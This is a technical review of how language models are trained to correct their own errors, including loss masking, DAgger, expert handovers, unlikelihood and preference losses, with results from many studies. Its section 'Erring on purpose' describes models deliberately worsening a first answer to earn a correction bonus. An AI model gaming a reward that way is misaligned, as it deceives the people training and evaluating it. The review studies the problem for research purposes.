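| Fine-tuning data | First attempt right | Spoiled | Repaired | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 41.4 |
| Wrong, then right | 55.4 | 19.6 | 5.4 | 41.2 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 54.0 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 54.2 |
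| The same, plus right answers paired with right ones | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |

First attempts did not get noticeably worse, even though every first attempt in the "wrong, then right" data was wrong. This is further evidence that q does not apply to whole answers if those attempts counted toward the loss, but it is expected if they were masked. The differences between first attempts are also small enough to be due to chance, and greedy decoding could have hidden a rise in less likely errors.

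The same data did have a clear effect on the second attempt. A model trained only on examples with wrong first attempts can learn to change its answer without judging whether it was right, and this one changed a right answer to a wrong one on 19.6% of the problems. Adding examples in which both attempts were right cut that to 2.2%, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected.

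The designs of other correction studies prevent them from measuring how often a model makes the first error. Tsui planted the errors, so the tests measure how often models recover but not how often they would have erred. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the researchers caused errors by altering a model's internal representations until it went off topic. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on corrections, with the off-topic text masked. As corrections rose from 10% to 90% of the data, the model started again more often, but a new attempt was no more likely to be an improvement. The researchers had adjusted the strength of the alteration for each trained model to keep the first attempt equally difficult, which also removed any change in the first-error rate.

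A model's first attempts can get worse even when the error is masked during training. The small pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* trained models only on the correction tokens, and this could still reduce their accuracy when they solved problems from the beginning. The corrections replaced some or all of another kind of training, so accuracy may have fallen because the models got less of that training.

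### Erring on purpose

A model that imitates corrections also copies the errors, because they are in the data. Reinforcement learning could encourage errors too. If the reward is higher for fixing a wrong answer, a model can increase its reward by giving a wrong answer first and then fixing it.

Kumar and colleagues' own reinforcement learning method shows how this incentive can arise. Each attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of α times the improvement over the first. Two right attempts earn 2 in total, while a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 1 + α. They recommend an α above 1, so the second pattern earns more. If training credits the first attempt with the whole total, a model that can reliably answer correctly would earn the most by getting the first attempt wrong.

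Their model did not do this to any visible extent. Its first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Training also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which may have helped.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes training models to give an answer, consider an argument against it, and then keep or change it, with a reward for correcting a flawed first answer. The researchers write that they had seen models make the first answer worse so that they had something to correct, but they give no figures or examples.

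They therefore checked for it in their main experiments. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Models trained on the same problems with other rewards reached 54.1% to 55.3% for Qwen and 32.9% to 37.1% for Gemma, so general improvement was probably not hiding deliberate errors. One of those rewards, Kumar and colleagues' bonus with α set to 10, did not lower first-answer accuracy either.

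## Does it matter whose errors the corrections repair?

The error in a training example that shows a correction can come from three places. A program can insert it into a correct solution, as in Ye and colleagues' pretraining study. A teacher model can make it, by accident or on request, as GPT-4o did for AgentRefine. Or the model being trained can make it, which is called an on-policy error.

Inserted errors take the least work, because the program that inserts them can record where each one is and what the right step was. Teachers' errors are already in their transcripts, but a strong teacher makes few of them, and they may differ from a small student's errors. On-policy errors are the ones the model will have to repair, but someone has to find them and write the repairs. They also go out of date, because a model's mistakes change as it trains.

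### Practice on inserted errors

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model that has practised on inserted errors can correct real ones. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. In the training data, 80% of the worked solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four inserted errors. For each error, a program inserted a wrong step and the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" before the correct step. The loss excluded the wrong step but included the sentence and the correct step. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on correct solutions only.

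They took care to make the errors realistic. For multiplication, they studied the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions, then wrote a program that makes similar ones, such as wrongly carrying a 1 or changing a digit. For Sudoku, half of the inserted errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a square when more than one number was still possible.

The check on the multiplication errors used 100 real errors from each model. For each one, the program generated 10,000 wrong versions of the same step. The exact real error appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma. One match in 10,000 is a weak standard, but in about 70% of Qwen's cases the program gave the exact error a probability above 15%. There was no such check for Sudoku.

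The models then continued solutions that stopped just after an error. The real errors came from closely related models, the ones trained on correct solutions, so they were not strictly the model's own.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognized | Real errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

A likely reason for these drops is that the program inserted errors at random, mostly at steps the model could do correctly. A model that reads "17 × 6 = 112" and calculates 102 can notice the mismatch. If it wrote 112 because it calculated 112, there is no mismatch. Making the inserted errors look like real ones doesn't solve this problem, because the difficulty comes from the model's own weakness at that step.

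Qwen often recognized a real multiplication error without fixing it. It corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the real ones. Its repair rate, the share of recognized errors that it fixed, was 99% for inserted errors and 51% for real ones. It sometimes flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again, as one would expect if its calculation still gave the same result.

Wu and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how often a model that recognized an error without correcting it repeated the original step. They write that this almost always happened, but they also report that Qwen repeated the error in 25% of the cases it failed to correct. Qwen failed to correct 60 of 100 real errors, so 25% would be 15 repeats. It had announced a mistake in 38 of those 60 cases, so it could have repeated the original step in at most 15 of the 38, or about 40%.

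Training on inserted errors raised final accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma. Immediate corrections cannot explain all of Qwen's gain, since a model that recognizes 8% of its errors can solve at most 8% of the puzzles it would otherwise have failed. Learning to recognize bad moves may have helped Qwen avoid them, or Qwen may have recognized some errors later than the test allowed for.

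The researchers added Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, and they expected that to make self-correction easier. Recognition of real errors still collapsed. For multiplication, they also tried giving the recognition and correction steps up to twice as much weight in the loss, but this did not help.

The experiment did not include a model trained on its own errors. Both tasks have known correct steps, so a program could have found those errors and supplied the repairs. The results show that learning to correct inserted errors transfers poorly to real ones, but not whether training on real errors would have worked better. Artificial errors did help in Ye and colleagues' pretraining study, where models learned to repair nearly all of their own mistakes.

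### Corrections that go out of date

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own errors, but this was not enough either. At best, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points between the first and second attempts. They give two reasons.

One is that the errors came from the model as it was before training. During fine-tuning, the researchers measured how often the model corrected a fixed set of first attempts from the original model, and how often it corrected its own new first attempts. The correction rate rose on the fixed set, even for problems outside the training data, but fell on the new attempts.

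The same gap appeared in programming. After fine-tuning on corrections, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Before fine-tuning, revision had raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7%.

The other reason is that fine-tuned models often resubmitted their first answer with few or no changes. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem. A model can earn full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. If both strategies work on the training problems, the reward does not favour learning to correct.

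Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe (2024), discourages repetition in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and heavily penalizes any change in how the model writes its first one, so the model can increase its reward mainly by improving on the first answer in its second attempt. The second stage rewards both answers and adds the bonus for improvement described earlier, which becomes a penalty if the second attempt turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

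The table shows the results on 500 mathematics problems, with and without parts of the method.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 |
| No new first attempts from the model in training | 60.4% | 60.6% | 0.2 |

The last row is the most direct evidence that a model benefits from practising on its current errors. Without that practice, the gain from a second attempt fell from 22 problems to one. Even with the full method, the model corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with about 10% before training.

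### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for covariate shift. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, describes it as a repeated cycle:

1. The current model attempts the task.
2. An expert gives the correct action for every situation the model reached.
3. The model trains on those actions, together with the data from earlier rounds.

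DAgger never uses the model's own actions as training targets. If the model writes "17 × 6 = 112", the expert provides 102 as the target after "17 × 6 =" and an objection as the target after "112". DAgger therefore supplies the right step at the point where the model went wrong, which loss masking does not.

Lauffer explains why this is awkward to apply to language model agents. The expert gives only one action at a time, and no one carries it out, so there is no finished task for a test to check. The expert must also reread the history at every step, which takes a lot of compute when the history is long.

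### A teacher that knows the answer

Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better than Your Teacher*, adapted DAgger by giving the teacher information that the student lacks. In their method, LEAP, a student attempts text-based household tasks and a teacher, GPT-4o, reviews the failed attempts. The teacher is told where every object is. It selects steps to correct and rewrites their reasoning and action, but it must not reveal the information it was given. For example, if the student is searching drawers one by one for a phone, the teacher might suggest trying a desk because phones are often found there. The student then trains on the rewritten steps, with its own earlier steps as context, and the cycle repeats.

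The paper proves a limit on how far the student can fall short of the teacher. After N rounds, at least one of the resulting students satisfies

J(student)/T ≥ J(teacher)/T − H(ε + γ)

where J is the total reward over a task of T steps. H is the most that a single wrong step can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. The gap ε measures how far even the best possible student must differ from a teacher that knows more, and γ is a learning shortfall that shrinks over the rounds. If H stays fixed, the total shortfall grows in proportion to T, not T². But if one mistake can ruin the rest of a task, H can itself grow with T, and quadratic growth returns.

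One round of corrections raised an 8-billion-parameter student's success rate from 65.7% to 91.0% on household tasks unlike those in training. After three rounds it was 91.8%, while GPT-4o, working without the hidden information, reached 65.7%. The student's average score on a shopping task rose from 29.4 to 61.8. A 70-billion-parameter student improved from 60.3% to 71.8% on tasks that involve writing system commands.

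Choudhury and Sodhi also tested whether the hidden information alone explained the gains. They had the well-informed teacher complete the household tasks itself and trained a student on its successful transcripts. That student succeeded only 42.5% of the time, and they conclude that students need corrections in situations they have reached themselves. But 42.5% is also well below the 65.7% that the student reached with ordinary demonstrations. The teacher's transcripts may have lacked useful exploration as well as recovery from errors, because a teacher that knows where the phone is rarely shows how to search for it.

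Another experiment suggests that most of the improvement came from the hidden information. When the teacher corrected the student's steps without using it, one round raised success only from 65.7% to 73.1%. When the teacher used it discreetly, success reached 91.0%. When the teacher revealed it freely, success fell to 5.2%, because the student had learned to rely on facts it had no access to.

### Handing over partway

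In on-policy expert corrections, an expert finishes a task that the student started, and only the expert's turns count toward the loss. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, the expert took over at a random point in roughly the first 30 turns and was not told that another model had written the history. In one example, the student failed for 29 turns to find the faulty code, which the expert then found and fixed. Because each run reaches an end, the developer can test the result and keep only successful runs.

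The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter student, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the student's earlier training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert transcripts | 36.0% |
| 961 expert and 961 handover transcripts | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert and 961 handover transcripts | 40.0% |
| With handover transcripts, student's turns not masked | 31.8% |

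The model trained on the even mixture also had a solve rate 4.6 percentage points higher than the model trained on 2,000 expert transcripts alone, a relative gain of 13%. Chance could account for much of this gain, since Slinko and colleagues saw a slightly larger difference, 4.8 points, between two single attempts by one model. However, the even mixture also did better than 3,000 expert transcripts.

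Removing the mask had a larger effect and wiped out nearly all the benefit. The pull towards the data's error rate does not explain this well, since the student's turns should contain errors at roughly the student's own rate. Training the student on a fixed sample of its own turns may have strengthened habits that were already common. Training the same student only on its own complete, successful runs also severely reduced its performance. However, the mask made no difference for a 7-billion-parameter student, which solved 17% of the problems in a smaller benchmark with or without it.

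A transcript could pass the tests and still be a poor training example, so the researchers also removed transcripts in which an agent took an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row. Without this filter, the larger student solved 36.4% of the problems instead of 40.0%.

Because the handover point is random, many of the student's turns contain no mistake, and the method may help partly by showing how an expert continues from unfamiliar but sound work. Later handovers give the student more time to make mistakes. Students trained on handovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the problems, but the highest and lowest results differ by only eight problems.

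### Finishing one's own failed attempt

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, used no expert. They took a reasoning model's failed solutions to mathematics problems, cut each one off halfway, and had the same model continue it five times. They trained on the continuations that reached the right answer, masking the original half.

They compared recovery training with rejection fine-tuning on the same number of transcripts, 6,000. With models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, recovery training scored higher on all seven benchmarks, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after rejection fine-tuning and 37.5% after recovery training. On another set of competition problems, the model trained on recoveries wrote "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29 for the one trained with rejection fine-tuning.

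These gains may not come from practice on errors. Nobody checked whether the retained halves contained errors, and a failed solution may go wrong only in its second half. The two datasets probably also differ in difficulty, because recovery examples come only from problems the model got wrong at least once, while rejection fine-tuning can also use problems it always gets right.

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from attempts that had definitely failed. A 9-billion-parameter agent, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted command-line tasks, and the researchers saved the state of the machine after each failure. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continued from that state. It was told that the attempt had failed but was not shown the hidden tests, so it had to find the fault itself. The researchers also gave it detailed instructions for inspecting and repairing the work, but removed them before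 training the agent.

They fine-tuned the agent on about 6,000 successful recoveries, computing the loss only on the teacher's tokens. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, both on new tasks and on repairing its own recent failures. A queue supplied the newest failures first, so the errors stayed close to those the current model would make.

Fine-tuning raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 20.2% to 25.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 28.0%, and the version with recovery tasks reached 34.8%, or about six more tasks solved. Xie and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the mismatch between hand-made and natural errors. But they did not train the same agent on inserted errors, so they cannot tell how much of the benefit came from using the agent's own failures and how much from practising recovery at all.

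### The missing target at the first attempt

The methods that mask the beginning of a transcript differ from DAgger in what they teach about the original error.

| Method | Who writes the correction | Trains the right step where the error occurred |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Expert | Yes |
| LEAP | Teacher with hidden information | Yes, at the steps it corrects |
| On-policy expert corrections | Expert | No |
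| Reflective Recovery | The model itself | No |
| ReTerm, fine-tuning stage | Stronger model | No |

Like masking, the last three methods don't train the model on a correct first attempt, which may be why mixing in complete, correct transcripts worked well. On-policy expert corrections did best when combined with ordinary expert transcripts. When Chen and colleagues replaced 4,000 of 10,000 recovery examples with ordinary correct solutions, accuracy on another year's AIME rose from 60.0% to 62.0%, and three of the other four scores improved.

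None of the five methods trains the model to imitate the errors, but their results are mostly final success rates, not first-error rates.

### Simulated tool failures

Some failures, such as a server timing out or returning garbled data, don't depend on which model sends the request, and a program can reproduce the resulting messages exactly. Inserting such failures into transcripts should work better than inserting reasoning errors, because the model sees the same messages in training as in use.

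Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built more than 50,000 transcripts around simulated failures of this kind. Where a tool call failed, GPT-5 wrote a recovery, such as waiting and trying again or switching to another tool. The loss gives extra weight to the recovery steps:

L = L_all + λ · L_recovery

L_all is the ordinary loss on successful transcripts, L_recovery is the same loss on the recovery tokens alone, and λ sets the extra weight on those tokens. When it runs, the system also looks up the most similar case in a list of more than 55 failures and applies the response recommended for that case.

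The table shows the share of failures each agent recovered from. The first column of results is for agents trained on ordinary successful tool use.

| Model | Ordinary training | PALADIN without the look-up | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

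Training on simulated failures helped three of the models a great deal even without the look-up, but Llama's whole gain came from the look-up. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly reflect how closely the agents' recoveries resembled the ones GPT-5 writes. Vuddanti and colleagues also report strong results on failures outside the list, but the scores they quote match those in the main test, so these results add no separate evidence.

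### Are real errors necessary?

Some kinds of improvement don't require real errors. Training on inserted errors improved Sudoku accuracy for two of Wu and colleagues' models, and most of the PALADIN models learned from simulated failures to recover more often. Real errors are also not always enough, since Kumar and colleagues' model gained little from fine-tuning on its own errors.

The evidence that training on a student's own errors helps comes mainly from SCoRe, where training without newly generated first attempts eliminated almost all of the improvement from the first attempt to the second. Most of the other studies compare recovery training with error-free examples or with ordinary reinforcement learning. Those comparisons can show that practice in difficult situations is useful, but a student might learn just as much from repairing another small model's mistakes.

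A better test would train copies of one model on three different sets of masked errors: some inserted by a program, some made by another model, and some made by the model itself. The same teacher would write all the corrections, and the evaluation would use new errors made by each trained copy. Multiplication would suit this test because a program can find every mistake and supply the right step.

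Whose errors the corrections repair may matter most when nothing outside the model reveals the errors. A "file not found" message appears whoever mistyped the path, but a model that checks a multiplication by repeating the same faulty calculation won't find its mistake. The results of Xie and colleagues fit this idea. After training, their agent recovered from no more than 32% of its errors in planning, implementation, checking and time management. Its recovery rate was higher only for misused commands, which often produce an error message.

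## Can training push the error's probability down directly?

Masking takes an error out of the loss, so nothing directly pushes its probability up or down. Unlikelihood training adds a downward push. For an unwanted token with probability p, the extra loss is

U = − log(1 − p)

This is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The unlikelihood penalty can help when every transcript of a problem contains the same mistake at the same point. Masking leaves the model with no target there, but the penalty still makes the mistake less likely. If only one other token were possible, its probability would be 1 − p, and penalizing the error would be the same as training on the right answer. But models choose among many thousands of tokens, and the penalty does not specify which of the others should become more likely.

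### Where the lost probability goes

The loss U rises with p at a rate of 1/(1 − p). Raising the unwanted token's own score s raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), and raising the score sⱼ of another token lowers p at a rate of p · pⱼ. Multiplying these rates gives the gradient:

∂U/∂s = p

∂U/∂sⱼ = − p · pⱼ / (1 − p)

A training step moves each score against its gradient. The unwanted token's score falls in proportion to p, and the other scores rise by the same total amount, divided according to how likely those tokens already were.

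Suppose the error has a probability of 0.5, the right token 0.3, and two other wrong tokens 0.15 and 0.05. One step of size 1 changes their scores by −0.5, +0.3, +0.15 and +0.05. The table compares the result with a step of ordinary training on the right token and with one that combines the two.

| | Error | Right token | Wrong token A | Wrong token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
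| Unlikelihood on the error | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary loss on the right token | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Unlikelihood training alone raises the probability of the right token, but also of the other wrong tokens. The right token gains the most here only because it started as the second most likely. If wrong token A had started at 0.30 and the right token at 0.15, A would have risen to 0.43 and the right token only to 0.19.

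In this example, ordinary training on the right token lowers the error's probability more than the unlikelihood penalty does. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) points out that ordinary training already lowers this probability and that the penalty only reinforces the effect.

### Reversing the ordinary loss

A simpler way to penalize a token is to reverse the sign of the ordinary loss and minimize log p. The push on the unwanted token's score is then 1 − p instead of p. The two methods push equally hard at p = 0.5 and differ more as p approaches 0 or 1.

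| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from unlikelihood | Push from the reversed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes less as the unwanted token becomes rarer, so for an error the model seldom makes, such as 112 with a probability of 0.01, it is almost the same as masking. The reversed loss pushes harder as the token becomes rarer, and it has no minimum. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the reversed loss also gives the model no target to learn.

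Pushing down a rare wrong token can also lower the probability of the right one. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 0.97, the right token 0.02, and a second wrong token 0.01. One step of the reversed loss on the second wrong token cuts its probability to about 0.001, but also raises the first wrong token's to 0.99 and lowers the right token's to 0.008. *SPS* (2026), which studies the problem in reinforcement learning, calls this the squeezing effect, in which the most likely token gains the probability that the others lose. Unlikelihood would barely change any of the three probabilities.

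### From repetition to contrast

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced the method in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages with greedy decoding. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. When they penalized every word that had already appeared in the passage during training, unless it was the correct next word, the rate fell to 28%. Another 1,500 updates, half of which penalized repeated sequences in the model's own continuations, cut it to 6%. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

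*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticizes unlikelihood training for raising the probability of irrelevant tokens. It also shows that penalties on different tokens can work against each other. If two unwanted tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty on the first raises the second's score by 0.15, while the second's own penalty lowers it by only 0.10. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* avoids this conflict by penalizing the tokens' combined probability, which lowers all their scores.

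Jiang and colleagues' alternative, the contrastive token loss, compares unwanted tokens with the right one. For a single unwanted token it is

log(1 + exp(s_unwanted − s_right))

This raises the right token's score and lowers the unwanted token's score by the same amount, without changing any other score. In the four-token example, one step would lower the error's probability to 0.26 and raise the right token's to 0.55, leaving the other two almost unchanged.

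GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with each loss. Under greedy decoding, 51% of four-token sequences were repeats after ordinary training, 14% after both stages of unlikelihood training, and 0.8% with the contrastive loss. However, the contrastive loss made the model much worse at predicting short passages. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 64, compared with 26 after ordinary training and 27 after unlikelihood training. When human judges compared passages without heavy repetition, they preferred the contrastive model's text to the unlikelihood model's by 48% to 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

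The contrastive token loss requires the correct token, which a developer with a flawed transcript may not have. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) instead draws a substitute from the model's own predictions. For each token of a bad reply, the method samples an alternative from the model's other most likely next tokens and trains the model to score it above the unwanted token.

They tested this on a 400-million-parameter chatbot that sometimes contradicted itself. A classifier judged 79.3% of the original model's replies consistent. That share rose to 92.3% after unlikelihood training and to 95.3% after training with their loss. A second round of training with their loss, on the model's own replies labelled by a classifier, raised the 95.3% to 96.5%.

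The substitute token can itself be wrong. In the four-token example, the method would pick the second most likely token 60% of the time, whether or not it was right. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the model must already be good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives, which is least likely to be true where it makes mistakes.

### The harmless words in a wrong step

Most of the tokens in an error step are usually harmless. In "17 × 6 = 112", only the last token is wrong. If a developer applies an unlikelihood penalty to the whole line, the harmless tokens may receive most of the downward push, because the push on each token equals its probability. An equals sign with a probability of 0.99 receives a push 99 times as large as a "112" with a probability of 0.01.

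Some methods apply the penalty despite this drawback. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies unlikelihood to every token of the wrong solutions to which a model assigns the highest probability. The penalty has the most effect on those solutions, but they contain many predictable and correct tokens.

*Pivot-SD* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of penalizing fewer tokens in an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in each one as it becomes confident about it. The model made four attempts at each of 200 training questions. In each attempt, the researchers picked the ten tokens that most reduced the model's uncertainty about the remaining blanks. They applied the ordinary loss to these tokens if the final answer was right and the unlikelihood loss if it was wrong.

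For comparison, they trained on all tokens still blank at the same ten moments. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The original model averaged 45.5%.

| Attempts used | Ten chosen tokens | All blanks at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Successful only | 45.9% | 45.6% |
| Successful, with failed ones penalized | 51.1% | 47.7% |

The choice of tokens hardly mattered for successful attempts, but it made a 3.4-point difference once failed attempts were included. This suggests that much of the damage came from penalizing harmless tokens. Penalizing fewer tokens was not enough by itself, since a version that trained on one random blank at each of the ten moments scored 47.8%. The two results for successful attempts come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

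For ordinary left-to-right models, *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) proposes penalizing only the tokens in a failed transcript where the model was most uncertain. This avoids penalizing punctuation and set phrases, but it also leaves confident mistakes unpenalized.

### What a careless model would write

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, choose which tokens to penalize by comparing a model with a deliberately careless version of itself. The model first solves a problem and then writes an instruction describing a bad habit that could spoil the solution, such as rushing through a certain kind of step without checking it. A frozen copy of the model reads the solution twice, with and without this instruction, and computes the probability of each token both times. The size of the penalty depends on a gate:

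G = max(0, p_careless − p_normal)

If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the gate is 0.2. A comma with a probability of 0.99 with or without the instruction has a gate of 0 and receives no penalty.

The method never checks whether a solution is right, so the gate finds tokens that carelessness makes more likely, whether or not they are errors. Pei and colleagues tested how well the gate filters out style tokens, such as punctuation and words like "so" and "the". With instructions about bad habits, the average gate was still about 3.5 times as large for style tokens as for mathematical tokens. The ratio was 5.4 for an earlier method, which had the model imitate a copy of itself with access to the answers. The newer method is better, but it is still far from isolating the flawed steps.

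The instruction may not need to describe a flaw. When the researchers replaced it with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia, a 4-billion-parameter model still got results competitive with the standard method's. In a version that uses the penalty as a reward signal, as in reinforcement learning, the Wikipedia passages gave the best average results at all three model sizes.

Pei and colleagues also changed the penalty. They argue that ordinary unlikelihood causes "gradient explosions" when a token's probability p is close to 1. The loss does grow without limit there, but the gradient on the token's score equals p, or G · p with the gate, so it never exceeds 1. Their own appendix derives the same formula. The loss's derivative with respect to p contains the factor 1/(1 − p), but this cancels when the gradient passes through the step that converts scores into probabilities.

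The concern behind the claim is still reasonable, because unlikelihood does push hardest on the tokens the model is most sure of, and many of these are harmless. Pei and colleagues use a bounded penalty instead:

G / (2 − p)

The bounded penalty's gradient on the token's score is G · p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², where G is the gate. Without G, the gradient peaks at one eighth when p is two thirds and falls to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The penalty protects commas, but also confident mistakes. If the model normally gives an error a probability of 0.99, the gate cannot exceed 0.01, and the rest of the gradient shrinks the push by another factor of about 100.

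A second term in the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Without it, training of a 4-billion-parameter model became unstable and collapsed after about 120 steps.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics problems without using the answers. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion and 6.0 for the 8-billion. Training the models to imitate copies of themselves that had the answers raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. In the 4-billion-parameter model, phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from an average of 3.6 per answer to 7.5, whereas imitation reduced them to 2.2.

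Part of the improvement may come from restoring an ability the model already had. In the main tests, Qwen3's "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering, was off. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.4% to 31.3%, but the model scored 69.1% before this training with thinking mode on. With thinking mode on, the method raised average accuracy by 3.0 points, and more than half of that gain came from a single benchmark.

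### Right and wrong actions at the same step

For agents, Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, pair each right action with a wrong one that the student would probably have taken in the same situation. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. If π is the probability the model gives to an action and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, the loss is

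− log σ( β · [ log(π(right)/π₀(right)) − log(π(wrong)/π₀(wrong)) ] )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the right action becomes more likely relative to the wrong one, compared with the frozen copy.

To find the wrong actions, the student reads an expert's transcript up to a given step and proposes four next actions. The method discards proposals that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's, and uses the most likely remaining one as the wrong action. The proposals are never run, so a training step takes only 1.6 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 13.6 times for reinforcement learning. The student makes new proposals in each of five rounds, which keeps the errors close to the ones it currently makes.

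Unlike a mask, this method lowers the error's probability and supplies the right step in the same situation. But the situations all come from the expert's transcripts, so the student doesn't practise in situations that its own mistakes would create. The method also counts any action that differs from the expert's as wrong, even if it would have worked.

Chen and Yuille show each pair in several formats, for example with different names for the same tool, so that the model learns the decision rather than the wording. In some examples they insert a failed tool call before the expert's action. The model sees the failed call as context but isn't trained to produce it, as with a mask. The table gives success rates for a 9-billion-parameter model on tool use (StableToolBench), customer service (τ-bench retail) and recorded web browsing (Mind2Web).

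| Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert actions | 78.5% | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| Expert actions in several formats | 92.2% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1% | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.6% | 40.0% | – |

On StableToolBench, most of the gain came from the extra formats. On the other two benchmarks, most of it came from adding the preference stage. That stage also continues ordinary training on the expert's actions, so the contrast with wrong actions may not explain all of the gain from adding it. According to Chen and Yuille's analysis, the preference loss starts out with at most about a tenth of the ordinary loss's influence.

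The Mind2Web result measures the first-error rate almost directly, because the benchmark tests each step after a recorded history of correct steps. Failures fell from 47.6% with several formats to 35.6% with Agentic-DPO, although some of the actions counted as failures may have been valid alternatives to the recorded action.

### Side effects on the right answer

The preference loss depends only on the right action's probability relative to the wrong action's. If the right action's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while the wrong action's falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss still improves. The combined probability of all other actions has meanwhile risen from 0.2 to 0.7.

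This is why Chen and Yuille keep the ordinary loss on the expert's action during preference training. When they removed it, a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on StableToolBench fell from 90.9% to 72.5%, below the 83.4% it reached without preference training. When they skipped the initial fine-tuning on expert actions, accuracy was zero because the model's output did not follow the required format.

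Related examples can also interfere with each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment with 64 prompts in which training on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. With many pairs, each update also affected similar answers in other pairs. This could help explain why preferred answers sometimes become less likely during training.

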